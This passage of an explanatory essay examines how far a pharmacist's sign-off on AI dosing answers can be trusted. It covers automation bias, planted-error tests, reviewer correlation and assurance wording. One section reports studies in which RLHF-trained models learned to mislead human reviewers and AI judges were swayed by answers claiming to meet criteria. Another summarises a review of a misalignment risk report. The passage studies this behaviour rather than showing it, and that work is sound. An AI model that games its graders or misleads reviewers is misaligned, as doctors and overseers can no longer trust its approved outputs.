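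*Automation Bias in Mammography*, an earlier study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, found a similar weakness in radiologists. As Sánchez summarises it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%, so a reviewer's experience is a poor substitute for testing the reviewer.

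### Errors that leave nothing to see

A pharmacist can easily overlook an omission in an answer, even with the patient's chart open, because nothing in the text prompts her to look for it.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71. Together, the systems caught 93, and the 7 they all missed were omissions. For instance, Litvak had deleted from one paper the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. He didn't measure false alarms. He tested only AI reviewers, so the result can't show how often human reviewers miss omissions.

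There is less evidence on people, and it is less one-sided. Fox and colleagues note that the doctors in Biro's simulation caught omissions about as often as false statements, roughly a quarter to a third of each. This result comes from only four errors, but it suggests that people are bad at catching both kinds, and that machines may have a special weakness with omissions that people don't share.

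An AI system can still mislead people by what it fails to mark. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without prompts and 39% with them, although they had the complete images both times. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

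Omissions therefore belong in any planted-error test, but they are hard to create. Fox and colleagues tried to remove all trace of a fact from medical notes, and their checks confirmed success in only 71 of 126 attempts. The failures were usually because the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. If the hospital deletes the warning about kidney function but the answer still says "dose reduced for renal impairment", a pharmacist who approves the answer hasn't necessarily missed anything.

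Fox and colleagues also found a way to improve their AI reviewers. Their best conventional design caught 8.3% of notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of 6.5%. A prompt that told the model to list the facts in the consultation first, then look for each one in the note, caught 36.9%, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%. The researchers did not test this method on people, and their lead author works for Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems. But the pharmacist could quickly write down "kidneys, allergies, other drugs, monitoring" before she opens the answer, and the hospital could use planted omissions to test whether this helps.

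The hospital should report omissions separately from false statements, and severe errors separately from mild ones. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of tenfold overdoses but only half of the wrong intervals. A manager could then produce almost any combined catch rate between 50% and 95% by choosing how many of each to plant. The hospital also needs written criteria for severity. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of medical details without written criteria, the models agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

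### When experts disagree about the right answer

When the hospital plants an error, it knows the right answer because it started from one that two pharmacists had judged sound. For other answers, it has to ask experts, who often disagree with each other.

Researchers usually report such agreement in two ways. One is the share of cases in which two experts give the same verdict. This can be flattering when most verdicts are the same. Two pharmacists who each approve 90% of answers at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

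κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If those two pharmacists agreed on 91% of answers, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether AI answers were correct. Pairs of physicians agreed 84% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.61. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports 77% agreement between physicians on one set of cases and 88% on another. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three physicians had an average kappa of 0.81 overall, but their individual kappas were only 0.48 to 0.69 on whether an answer had applied the medical evidence properly. The pharmacist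 makes a similar judgment when she decides whether a guideline covers her patient.

The problem also arises outside medicine. When experts graded AI answers to business cases for *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), only 46.7% of pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other. This may be partly because the experts had written their own marking schemes.

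*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines why physicians disagreed about whether medical AI replies met particular criteria. They split on 22.5% of 29,511 cases, and few of the splits came from some physicians being stricter than others. They split on 13.2% of cases when there was no uncertainty and 13.4% when the question was clear but the medicine itself was uncertain. When the question lacked context or was ambiguous, they split on 28.0%.

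If two pharmacists disagree about an interval, the hospital should first check whether both had the same chart. Missing information accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement among the HealthBench physicians, so it won't explain every dispute. If the pharmacists still disagree, each can write down her reasons, and a third pharmacist can decide without knowing who wrote which. The third pharmacist should give more weight to a good source than to the number of people on each side. In the *EduPanel* experiment, one video placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and only the AI system flagged the mistake.

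Some disputes will remain because the guideline is vague or because competent pharmacists weigh the risks differently. A sign-off on a disputed answer shows only that one qualified pharmacist accepts it. If half of her colleagues would have chosen 72 hours, the doctor has good reason to want to know that, but can't learn it from the approval alone.

The hospital shouldn't count disputed answers as errors the pharmacist missed, but it should report how many it left out. Dong and colleagues sensibly excluded planted errors on which the experts had no clear consensus, so their 44% applies to fairly clear errors. Catch rates would probably be lower on borderline cases, and they couldn't be measured on some of those because nobody could say what counts as a catch.

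### From the experiments to daily work

We can't assume that the pharmacist would catch errors at any of these rates. The physicians in the Qazi trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, while she has 72 seconds per answer. They also knew that their mistakes wouldn't harm real patients. She may be more careful than they were because her patients are real, or less careful because she is on the 300th answer of her shift.

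Errors were also far more common in the experiments than in a reviewer's daily work. The AI advice was wrong in half the cases in one arm of the Qazi trial, in 12 of the last 40 mammograms in Dratsch's study, and in 4 of Biro's 18 drafts. Biro and colleagues thought the doctors in their study might have grown less vigilant because most drafts were sound. If so, reviewers could catch an even smaller share of errors in daily work, where errors are rarer.

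Newer models make this problem harder to study. In a second trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, averaged from three other AI models' verdicts. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that these physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

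This is encouraging, but the researchers wrote the errors, and other models may spot an inserted error more easily than one the model makes itself. If the other models have learned the same mistake, the traffic light will still be green. The trial also can't show how often ChatGPT-5.1 makes such errors on its own.

A hospital that writes its own planted errors has the same difficulty. People tend to plant the mistakes they can think of, such as misplaced decimal points, which current models rarely make. Litvak had to discard his first set of errors because the AI reviewers caught them too easily. If the hospital keeps testing its pharmacist with tenfold overdoses, her catch rate will stay high while the system's real errors shift to other kinds.

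An organization can build a better test by copying real errors from its own incident reports and from answers that reviewers have corrected. But somebody noticed these errors, so the test will still tend to overstate how many a reviewer catches.

To find the errors nobody noticed, the hospital has to audit a random sample of approved answers, with two pharmacists working out each dose from scratch. If 20 of every 875 approved answers are wrong, an audit of 100 will find about 2. If a better model got only 1% of answers wrong and the reviewer's error rates stayed the same, only about 2 in 940 approved answers would be wrong, and an audit of 100 would usually find none. The hospital would then have to audit thousands of answers to learn which kinds of error to plant.

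## Calculating what one approval, or many, should change

Suppose the hospital's planted-error test shows that the pharmacist does no better than the raters in Dong and colleagues' study, catching 44% of wrong answers and rejecting 10% of sound ones. A doctor with an approved answer wants to know how likely it is to be wrong.

Of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong and she approves 56 of them. She also approves 810 of the 900 sound ones. So 56 of her 866 approved answers are wrong, or 6.5%. If *b* is the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the general formula is:

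P(wrong | approved) = *bm* / (*bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*))

Her approval therefore lowers the chance of an error from 10% to 6.5%. If she caught 90% of the wrong answers, it would lower the chance to 1.2%. Her false alarms hardly matter to the doctor, because if she never rejected a sound answer, the chance after her approval would be 5.9% rather than 6.5%.

The same calculation is simpler in odds. Before the review, the odds that an answer is wrong are 1 to 9. Her approval multiplies them by *m*/(1 − *f*), which is 0.56/0.90, or 0.62. This ratio measures how strong her approval is as evidence, whatever the base rate. A ratio of 1 would mean her approval is no evidence, and ratios closer to 0 mean stronger evidence. Her rejection multiplies the odds by 0.44/0.10, or 4.4, so it is much stronger evidence than her approval. About a third of the answers she rejects are wrong.

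The doctor should use the base rate for his kind of question, if the hospital knows it. If 30% of the AI system's answers about patients with failing kidneys are wrong, then 21% of the ones she approves are wrong. If 1% of its answers about ear drops are wrong, then 0.6% of the ones she approves are wrong. Both calculations assume she catches the same share of errors on each kind of question, which the hospital would have to test.

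Her 44% catch rate is also uncertain. If it came from 100 planted errors, its 95% interval runs from about 35% to 54%, and the chance that an approved answer is wrong could be between 5.4% and 7.5%.

### Adding a second reviewer

The hospital could add a second pharmacist with the same error rates and release an answer only if both approve it. If their judgements are independent, they both approve a wrong answer with probability 0.56 × 0.56, or 31%, and 4.1% of the released answers are wrong.

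Two pharmacists probably won't be independent, since they may trust the same guideline or overlook the same kind of omission. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their verdicts on answers that are all wrong, or all sound. It is 0 if the verdicts are independent and 1 if they always match. The chance that both approve is then:

P(both approve | wrong) = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

P(both approve | sound) = (1 − *f*)² + *ρf*(1 − *f*)

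This is a special case of the formula for two dependent medical tests in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*, with the covariance between the tests written in terms of their correlation, as *Comparison of Two Bayesian Methods* defines it. The chance that a released answer is wrong is *b* times the first line, divided by the total chance that both approve, which is *b* times the first line plus (1 − *b*) times the second.

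| Review | Wrong answers released, of 100 | Sound answers released, of 900 | Chance that a released answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One pharmacist | 56 | 810 | 6.5% |
| Two, independent | 31 | 729 | 4.1% |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 44 | 770 | 5.4% |
| Two, the second copies the first | 56 | 810 | 6.5% |
| One who catches 90% | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second pharmacist catches only 22% of the errors the first one missed, half of what she would catch if her misses were independent of the first pharmacist's. One benefit of the correlation is that the two reject fewer sound answers between them. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, describe the same trade-off for patients who have two tests in a row. They also note that the dependence is hard to estimate from studies that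 evaluated each test separately. The hospital would therefore have to give both pharmacists the same planted errors and count how often they miss the same ones.

Studies of nurses who double-check medicines suggest that the second check often adds little. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a research review, reports that nurses were observed doing more than 90% of the required double-checks, but that only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one check and 2.12 with two. We would expect that difference if the second nurse caught 29% of the errors the first missed.

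A second AI reviewer doesn't remove the problem if the first reviewer is also an AI model. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics papers and recorded which ones each of six AI reviewers caught. Correlations between pairs of reviewers ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI choose the better of two responses. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. So 0.5 is a realistic correlation for strong AI reviewers. The correlation may be lower for a pharmacist paired with an AI model, but these studies didn't measure that.

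A common way to express the loss is the effective number of votes. For *n* reviewers with average correlation *ρ*, it is:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could never raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same quality. The effective number summarizes lost information, but as Hossain and colleagues warn, it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. For a particular answer, the hospital should use the chance that all its reviewers would approve it if it were wrong.

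Hiring more reviewers is also an expensive way to make up for weak ones. To get below the 1.2% that one pharmacist with a 90% catch rate achieves, the hospital would need five independent pharmacists who each catch 44%. Because any one of them could block an answer, together they would reject 41% of the sound answers.

### Reporting only the approvals

Now suppose the hospital sends each answer to three independent pharmacists and releases it if at least one approves. Released answers are truthfully labeled "approved by a pharmacist". A wrong answer is blocked only if all three catch the error, which happens 0.44³, or 8.5%, of the time. A released answer therefore has a 9.2% chance of being wrong, barely better than with no review.

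This can happen without anyone intending it. A doctor might resubmit a rejected answer on the next shift, and the pharmacist on duty might not see that a colleague had already rejected it.

Lawyers can do the same thing with expert witnesses. Gelbach (2014), in *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure*, gives the example of a defendant whose soil is contaminated. Each expert she hires runs a test that misses the contamination 25% of the time, and she calls only an expert whose test came back clean. Her chance of getting at least one clean result is 25% with one expert, 58% with three, and 99% with sixteen. An opponent who wanted a false finding of contamination would need about fifteen experts to have a better than even chance, because the test wrongly finds contamination only 5% of the time.

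A vendor that wants approvals is in the same position as the defendant. If its reviewers miss more than half of all errors, it needs few attempts to get a flawed output approved. Better reviewers make this harder but don't prevent it. With three pharmacists who each catch 90% of errors, reporting an approval whenever at least one of them approves would raise the chance that an approved output contains an error from 1.2% to 2.9%.

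Judge Richard Posner once proposed that lawyers should have to name every expert they had approached. Gelbach argues that disclosure would make hiring several experts less attractive without ending it, and that this may be fine, because several fully disclosed opinions can be more informative than one. The calculation for the three pharmacists supports him:

| Approvals out of three | Share of all answers | Chance that the answer is wrong |
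|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 26% | 16% |
| 1 | 6% | 57% |
| 0 | 1% | 90% |

The label "approved by a pharmacist" covers the first three rows. A doctor who knew that two of the three pharmacists had rejected his answer would have good reason to think it was wrong.

### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

All these figures assume that the pharmacist is less likely to approve a wrong answer than a sound one. If the AI system's wrong answers became as acceptable to her as its sound ones, her miss rate would rise to 90%, the same as the share of sound answers she approves. The ratio *m*/(1 − *f*) would be 1, and 10% of approved answers would be wrong, the same share as before the review.

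Training could push a model in this direction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce answers that get high ratings from people, or from a second model trained to predict people's ratings. Becoming more persuasive may be the easiest way for the model to get higher ratings.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small 2023 models, one to answer questions about long stories and one to write programs. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten student programmers had ten minutes to judge each program. The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people approved more of the wrong outputs. The share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1%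 after training with one scoring model, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The share of wrong programs approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

After the model was trained, the programmers spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests, so the reviewers hadn't become lazier. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the reviewers wrote, and its wrong answers about stories came with more convincing invented quotations. If the pharmacist's miss rate rose by 24 percentage points, as in the first setting, it would go from 56% to 80%, and the chance that an approved answer is wrong would go from 6.5% to 9.0%.

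Three other researchers, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, later checked the code and found serious problems, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The software had cut the stories so short during training that in about 87% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the right answer. The scoring model wasn't given the stories, so it could only reward answers that sounded right. The three researchers fixed these problems in one of the three settings and switched to a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer raised its score at the expense of accuracy.

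The critics did not repeat the experiment with human reviewers, and they don't dispute that training on human approval can reward misleading answers. They found that the effect disappeared with the newer model even when they used the shortened stories again, so the shortening can't be the whole explanation. The original researchers stand by their claim in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say they withheld the stories from the scoring model on purpose, because real people can't check a long document in a few minutes either.

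The critics seem to be right that the experiment is poor evidence about how well-run companies train their models. But it shows what can happen when the grader can't check the facts, and a pharmacist with 72 seconds and no access to the chart can't check them. If the vendor trained the next version of the system on her approvals, it would be rewarding outputs for winning her approval, whether or not they were correct.

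Later work has found similar weaknesses in AI graders. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model's answers increasingly included claims that they met the marking criteria as training went on, even when they lacked the derivation the question asked for, and the AI judge could still score them highly. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) found that a judge that read the candidate answer first approved 71.9% of wrong answers, even when told to reason step by step. Making the judge answer the question first gave it something to compare the candidate answer with, but when the judge's answer was wrong, training against it reproduced the mistake while the scores looked excellent throughout. Both papers tested AI judges, so it is still unclear how strongly current training methods affect human experts.

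A planted-error test might not reveal this problem, because training did not shape the planted errors. The pharmacist could keep catching 44% of them while approving nearly all of the system's own mistakes, and only an audit of approved answers would show it.

### What a clean sample shows about the rest

A manager who is deciding whether to extend the system to other wards cares about thousands of answers. Suppose the hospital draws 300 answers at random from last month's output, an expert checks them, and she finds no errors. If a share *p* of all the answers is wrong and she catches every error, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit:

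*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

If 1% or more of the answers were wrong, a sample of 300 would have at most about a one in twenty chance of containing no errors. For other sample sizes, the corresponding limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers, so the hospital would need about 3,000 answers with no errors to lower the limit to 0.1%.

An expert who catches only 44% of errors would find errors in a share 0.44*p* of the answers, so the limit on *p* rises to 1.0%/0.44, or about 2.3%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, she would have to check about 6,800 answers without finding an error. If the system's errors are mostly subtle, she would catch less than 44% of them, and the limit would be higher than 2.3%.

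The calculation depends on several other assumptions:

- The hospital chose the 300 at random from all the answers the manager cares about. If doctors sent in the ones they found interesting, the limit doesn't apply.
- The model, its instructions and the kind of question stay the same. A sample from March says little about an update installed in April.
- Errors are counted correctly in both directions. An expert with a 10% false alarm rate would reject about 30 of 300 sound answers, so "no errors found" means that someone looked at those again and cleared them, and that person could have cleared a real error too.

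The limit also applies only to the average error rate over all questions. If 2% of the questions concern patients with failing kidneys, a sample of 300 contains about six of them. Finding no errors in those six answers is compatible with an error rate of up to 39% on such questions, even if the expert misses nothing. A manager who wants to use the system on the kidney ward needs a separate sample of kidney questions.

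### A blind review of 100 medical claims

When a reviewer finds errors in a sample that isn't a simple random one, the arithmetic needs one more step. For example, in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026), an AI model answered 160 questions about European guidelines on heart disease. A smaller model split each answer into single claims and checked them against passages from the guidelines. The researchers wanted to know how many of the claims the smaller model accepted were wrong.

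Another model checked a sample of 300 accepted claims and disputed 11. A practising internist then reviewed all 11 disputed claims and 89 chosen at random from the rest, without seeing either model's verdict.

| Second model's verdict | Claims among the 300 | Reviewed | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 11 | 11 | 3 | 27.3% |
| Agreed | 289 | 89 | 2 | 2.2% |

She found five errors in 100 claims, but 5% would be too high an estimate for all accepted claims. Disputed claims make up 11% of the ones she reviewed and only 3.7% of the 300. To correct for this, the researchers weighted each error rate by the group's share of the 300:

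(289/300) × (2/89) + (11/300) × (3/11) ≈ 3.2%

The 95% interval is 0.7% to 6.7%. The paper says the unweighted figure would overstate the rate "roughly threefold", but 5% is only about 1.6 times 3.2%. It also calls the 3.2% a miss rate, but 3.2% is the share of accepted claims that are wrong, so it corresponds to the pharmacist's 6.5%, not her 56%.

The disputed claims were wrong about twelve times as often as the others, so the second model's objections are a good guide to where an expert should look first. But if 2.2% of the 289 other claims are wrong, that group contains six or seven errors, compared with three among the disputed claims. An expert who reviewed only the disputed claims would have missed about two thirds of the errors. Masimov and colleagues suggest that combining the two models could catch most of the remaining errors, because the second model had rejected three of the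 five wrong claims in the sample and found a fourth unverifiable. But that sample includes every disputed claim and less than a third of the others, so the five need the same weighting.

The 3.2% is also a rate per claim, but a doctor reads whole answers. The experiment produced 14,274 accepted claims in 1,920 runs, or about seven per run. If the errors were spread independently, about a fifth of the runs would include at least one wrong claim that the checker accepted. Many of these errors would probably be minor. One of the five errors gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of 170, which might not change what a doctor does. The same error appeared in a second answer and was counted twice, so the sample is somewhat less informative than 100 unrelated claims would be.

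The interval of 0.7% to 6.7% accounts for sampling error but assumes that the internist was always right. *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (2026), which uses the same kind of weighting to estimate how many database records match, states that the estimate is unbiased only if the reviewers make no mistakes. If the internist caught 44% of the wrong claims and raised no false alarms, the real rate would be about 7.2%, above the interval. If she wrongly rejected two sound claims among the 89, the estimate for that group would fall to zero.

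She was also the only expert involved, and she is one of the paper's authors. She had approved the questions and confirmed which of the claims the checker rejected were really wrong. The researchers acknowledge that a second clinician would have strengthened the results.

A wrong rejection would be easier to find than a missed error. Each of the five claims she rejected conflicts with a specific line in a guideline, so another doctor could confirm her rejections in a few minutes. To find errors she missed, he would have to check the other 95 claims.

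## How to word a statement that an output was reviewed

By now the hospital may know what its pharmacist checked, how many errors she misses and how likely an approved answer is to be wrong, but its website still says only that "every answer is checked by a pharmacist". Auditors and forensic examiners have both written rules about what they may say in this position. Auditors needed them because they sell checks of different depth, and forensic examiners because many had claimed too much in court.

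### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants check many things besides company accounts, such as a firm's carbon emissions figures. The international standard for this work, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, 2022), sets two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the accountant must reduce the risk of approving materially wrong information to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, she may accept a higher risk, but her work should still raise readers' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

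She does less work for limited assurance than for reasonable assurance. She may examine fewer items and rely mostly on questioning the company's staff and checking whether the figures look plausible together. For reasonable assurance, she would more often test the company's controls and get evidence from outside. Even then, her assurance is not absolute, because she tests samples, controls can fail, and much of her evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

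The two levels also have different forms of conclusion:

| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant's conclusion | In all material respects, the information meets the criteria | Based on the work done, nothing has come to my attention that causes me to believe it does not |
| Rough equivalent for the antibiotic answer | 350 mg every 48 hours is correct for this patient under the hospital's guideline | I compared the answer with the guideline and noticed nothing wrong |
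| What the pharmacist has to do | Work out the dose from the chart and look for omissions | Read the answer and open the guideline it cites |

A colleague who approves answers without reading them could truthfully use the second form, since nothing came to his attention either. The standard addresses this by requiring a summary of the work. A limited assurance report must also state that the accountant did less work than reasonable assurance requires, and that the resulting assurance is "substantially lower". The summary matters because limited assurance ranges from barely useful to just short of reasonable assurance, so two reports with the same conclusion can rest on very different amounts of work.

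Several of the standard's other rules would suit the pharmacist. An accountant may give separate conclusions at different levels, so the pharmacist could vouch for the dose and say only that she noticed no drug interactions. An accountant who can't get the evidence she needs must qualify her conclusion with an "except for", decline to give one, or withdraw, and a pharmacist without today's kidney results has the same choices. The accountant may mention an outside expert's help, but not in a way that implies she is less responsible for the conclusion. A pharmacist who used a second chatbot should likewise remain fully responsible for hers.

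Accountants also offer a service called agreed-upon procedures, in which they carry out checks the client has agreed to and report what they found without drawing a conclusion. This is probably the most honest model for a pharmacist with 72 seconds, who could report that the units, arithmetic and maximum dose were all fine and leave the conclusion to the doctor.

However, the hospital should not print "reasonable assurance" on its answers. Accountants who use the term under this standard must follow independence rules and work in a firm with a system of quality control. The standard treats the level of assurance as a matter of professional judgement, and accountants rarely put a number on it, but a hospital that plants errors in the queue can.

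Readers can miss the scope of a conclusion as easily as its level of assurance. A sample limited assurance report from IRBA, South Africa's audit regulator, covers only "the selected KPIs", meaning certain performance figures. Someone who finds such a report at the back of a brochure could assume that an accountant had checked all of it.

### Whether readers can tell the levels apart

There is little evidence that wording conveys the level of assurance to readers. In an experiment by Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart (2009), reported in *Assurance of Sustainability Reports*, MBA students found a company's report more reliable when someone had given assurance on it. But the level of assurance mattered mainly in combination with who had signed, and the students were most confident when a leading accounting firm gave reasonable assurance.

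These students had some business training and were reading a report because researchers had asked them to. A patient who has never heard of assurance levels is unlikely to work out from "nothing has come to our attention" that the reviewer did less work. The hospital should tell him directly what the pharmacist did and what she left out.

### What forensic examiners may not claim

Since 2018, the US Justice Department has issued rules on wording for its own forensic examiners, including those at the FBI. They don't bind state laboratories, which do most of the country's forensic work. Under the 2020 text for fingerprints, an examiner may not:

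- claim that fingerprint comparison is infallible or has a zero error rate
- assert that a print came from one person to the exclusion of everyone else
- use the phrase "reasonable degree of scientific certainty", or anything like it, unless a judge or the law requires it
- cite the number of comparisons in her career as a measure of how accurate this one is, though she may mention it to describe her experience

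The first rule ended fingerprint examiners' practice of testifying that their method had an error rate of zero and that any mistakes were the examiner's fault. Even if that were true, it wouldn't help a defendant, because an examiner always has to apply the method. The FBI's mistake about Brandon Mayfield had made the claim hard to defend, and so did a 2011 study in which Ulery and colleagues tested 169 examiners. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons between prints from different people and missed 7.5% of the true matches. A hospital would be making the same kind of evasive claim if it said that its procedure catches every dosing error when pharmacists follow it.

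The rule against "to the exclusion of everyone else" exists because nobody has compared the print with everyone else's. The phrase makes an expert's opinion sound like the result of a search or a calculation.

"Reasonable degree of scientific certainty" has no agreed scientific meaning, but a juror may hear it as a measurement. The phrase comes from courtrooms, and scientists don't use it in their own work. In 2016 the National Commission on Forensic Science, a federal advisory body, recommended dropping it, and later that year the Attorney General told Justice Department laboratories to stop using it. "Clinically validated" and "medical-grade review" have much the same problem when nobody defines them.

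Under the fingerprint rules, an examiner who identifies a print must present this as her opinion, which the rules define as meaning that she would not expect to see the same arrangement of features in a print from another source. This is a real improvement, but it still leaves the jury without an error rate, because the rules stop examiners from inventing numbers but don't themselves require measured ones. A hospital that has tested its pharmacist can include the result in its statement.

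### Listing what the evidence permits

Li and colleagues want each link behind an oversight claim marked as supported, unsupported or assumed. They also propose a short report, called the licensing statement, on what follows from those marks. A conclusion is licensed if the evidence supports every link it needs. It is conditionally licensed if at least one link is assumed and none is unsupported, and the writer must then explain how someone could test the assumption. It is not licensed if any link is unsupported, which can mean merely that the tests were inconclusive.

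In the example, a university uses an AI tutor and worries that the tutor gives in to false claims about what a professor believes. A second model, the monitor, reads the tutor's reasoning and its answers.

| What the university might want to do | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use the monitor to flag answers that the false claim changed | Licensed | The monitor was right in all 22 test cases |
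| Treat the tutor's answer as based on its written reasoning | Conditionally licensed | Nobody has tested whether the answer depends on that reasoning |
| Show students the reasoning as an account of how the tutor reached its answer | Not licensed | The tests did not establish that it is one |

The last row is the most useful, because it rules out something the university would probably have done without thinking about it.

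The paper also shows, presumably by accident, how a summary can claim more than its evidence supports. The short version of the statement endorses the monitor for "cases like these". The full version in the appendix limits this to "within the evaluated set" and explains that the researchers picked those cases using results from a different experiment. Even with 22 correct out of 22, the 95% interval for the monitor's accuracy extends down to 84.6%. Anyone who shortens a longer statement to a one-line label can make the same mistake.

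Unlike a sign-off, a licensing statement concerns a method of oversight tested on certain cases. It can be written without checking today's answer, so it could be entirely accurate while the dose on the screen is wrong. The pharmacist's approval concerns that dose but usually leaves open what the doctor may do with it. She could use the three licensing verdicts to make this clear. If the patient's weight is the only thing she assumed, then "350 mg is right for this patient" is conditionally licensed, and a nurse can test the assumption by weighing him. "The system is ready for the children's ward" is not licensed, because one adult's dose doesn't support it.

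### A certificate that needs no expert

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a "reliance certificate" for single recommendations that nobody can check against a known correct answer. The certificate is based entirely on how the model behaves when someone changes the question. They tried it on choices between two options, so suppose the doctor asks whether the interval should be 48 or 72 hours and the AI system recommends 48.

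| Test | Example | Result if the model changes its preference |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Ask it again several times | No warrant |
| Change only the form | Put 72 hours first in the list | No warrant |
| Narrow the case | Add that the patient is 85 | Conditional warrant |
| Widen the case | Ask about patients with milder kidney disease | Basic warrant |

A recommendation that survives all four tests gets "strong warrant". Vardi and Sedoc use "warrant" to mean the range of circumstances in which a recommendation is supported, which they distinguish from whether it is correct.

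They had a second model write the altered questions, and independent raters agreed that 23 of 24 sampled alterations were of the intended type. On 40 questions that experts had sorted in advance, recommendations in higher categories got higher certificates on average. The average never fell from one category to the next higher one in any of six models, and a statistical test supported the trend in five. In a separate set of 100 questions, people agreed with each other more about recommendations with stronger certificates. The link was positive in all seven models tested and statistically significant in six.

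This is decent evidence that the certificate measures more than noise, but people can agree on a wrong answer. An AI system can also make the same mistake however the doctor words the question, and still get a strong certificate.

Medical advice should also change with the patient. If the doctor adds that the patient is on dialysis, a good system may well change its answer and get only "conditional warrant", while a system that ignores kidney function could get "strong warrant" for the same question. The hospital should not print the category next to a dose, because most doctors would take "strong warrant" to mean strong evidence that the dose is right.

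The certificate would be more useful to the pharmacist before she signs. If the recommendation changes when a certain second drug is added to the patient's listed medications, she knows to look for that drug in the chart. Her sign-off can then supply a comparison with the facts about this patient by a person accountable for it, which the certificate lacks.

### A conclusion with its reasons attached

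In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) was low. The evaluation organisation METR reviewed this argument, and its review is a good example of how to word a conclusion. The review covers a report about a company's models, not any single output, so it doesn't show whether a particular answer is right.

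In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with the section, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

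"METR agrees that the risk is low" would be a true summary but a bad one, because it leaves out METR's reason. A reader would probably conclude that the safeguards work, and might go on believing that after Anthropic released a more capable model. Including the reason would let the reader see what the conclusion depends on.

The reviewers also disclosed that they had used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their own review "relatively lightweight". They said Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or to veto it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but changed no conclusions.

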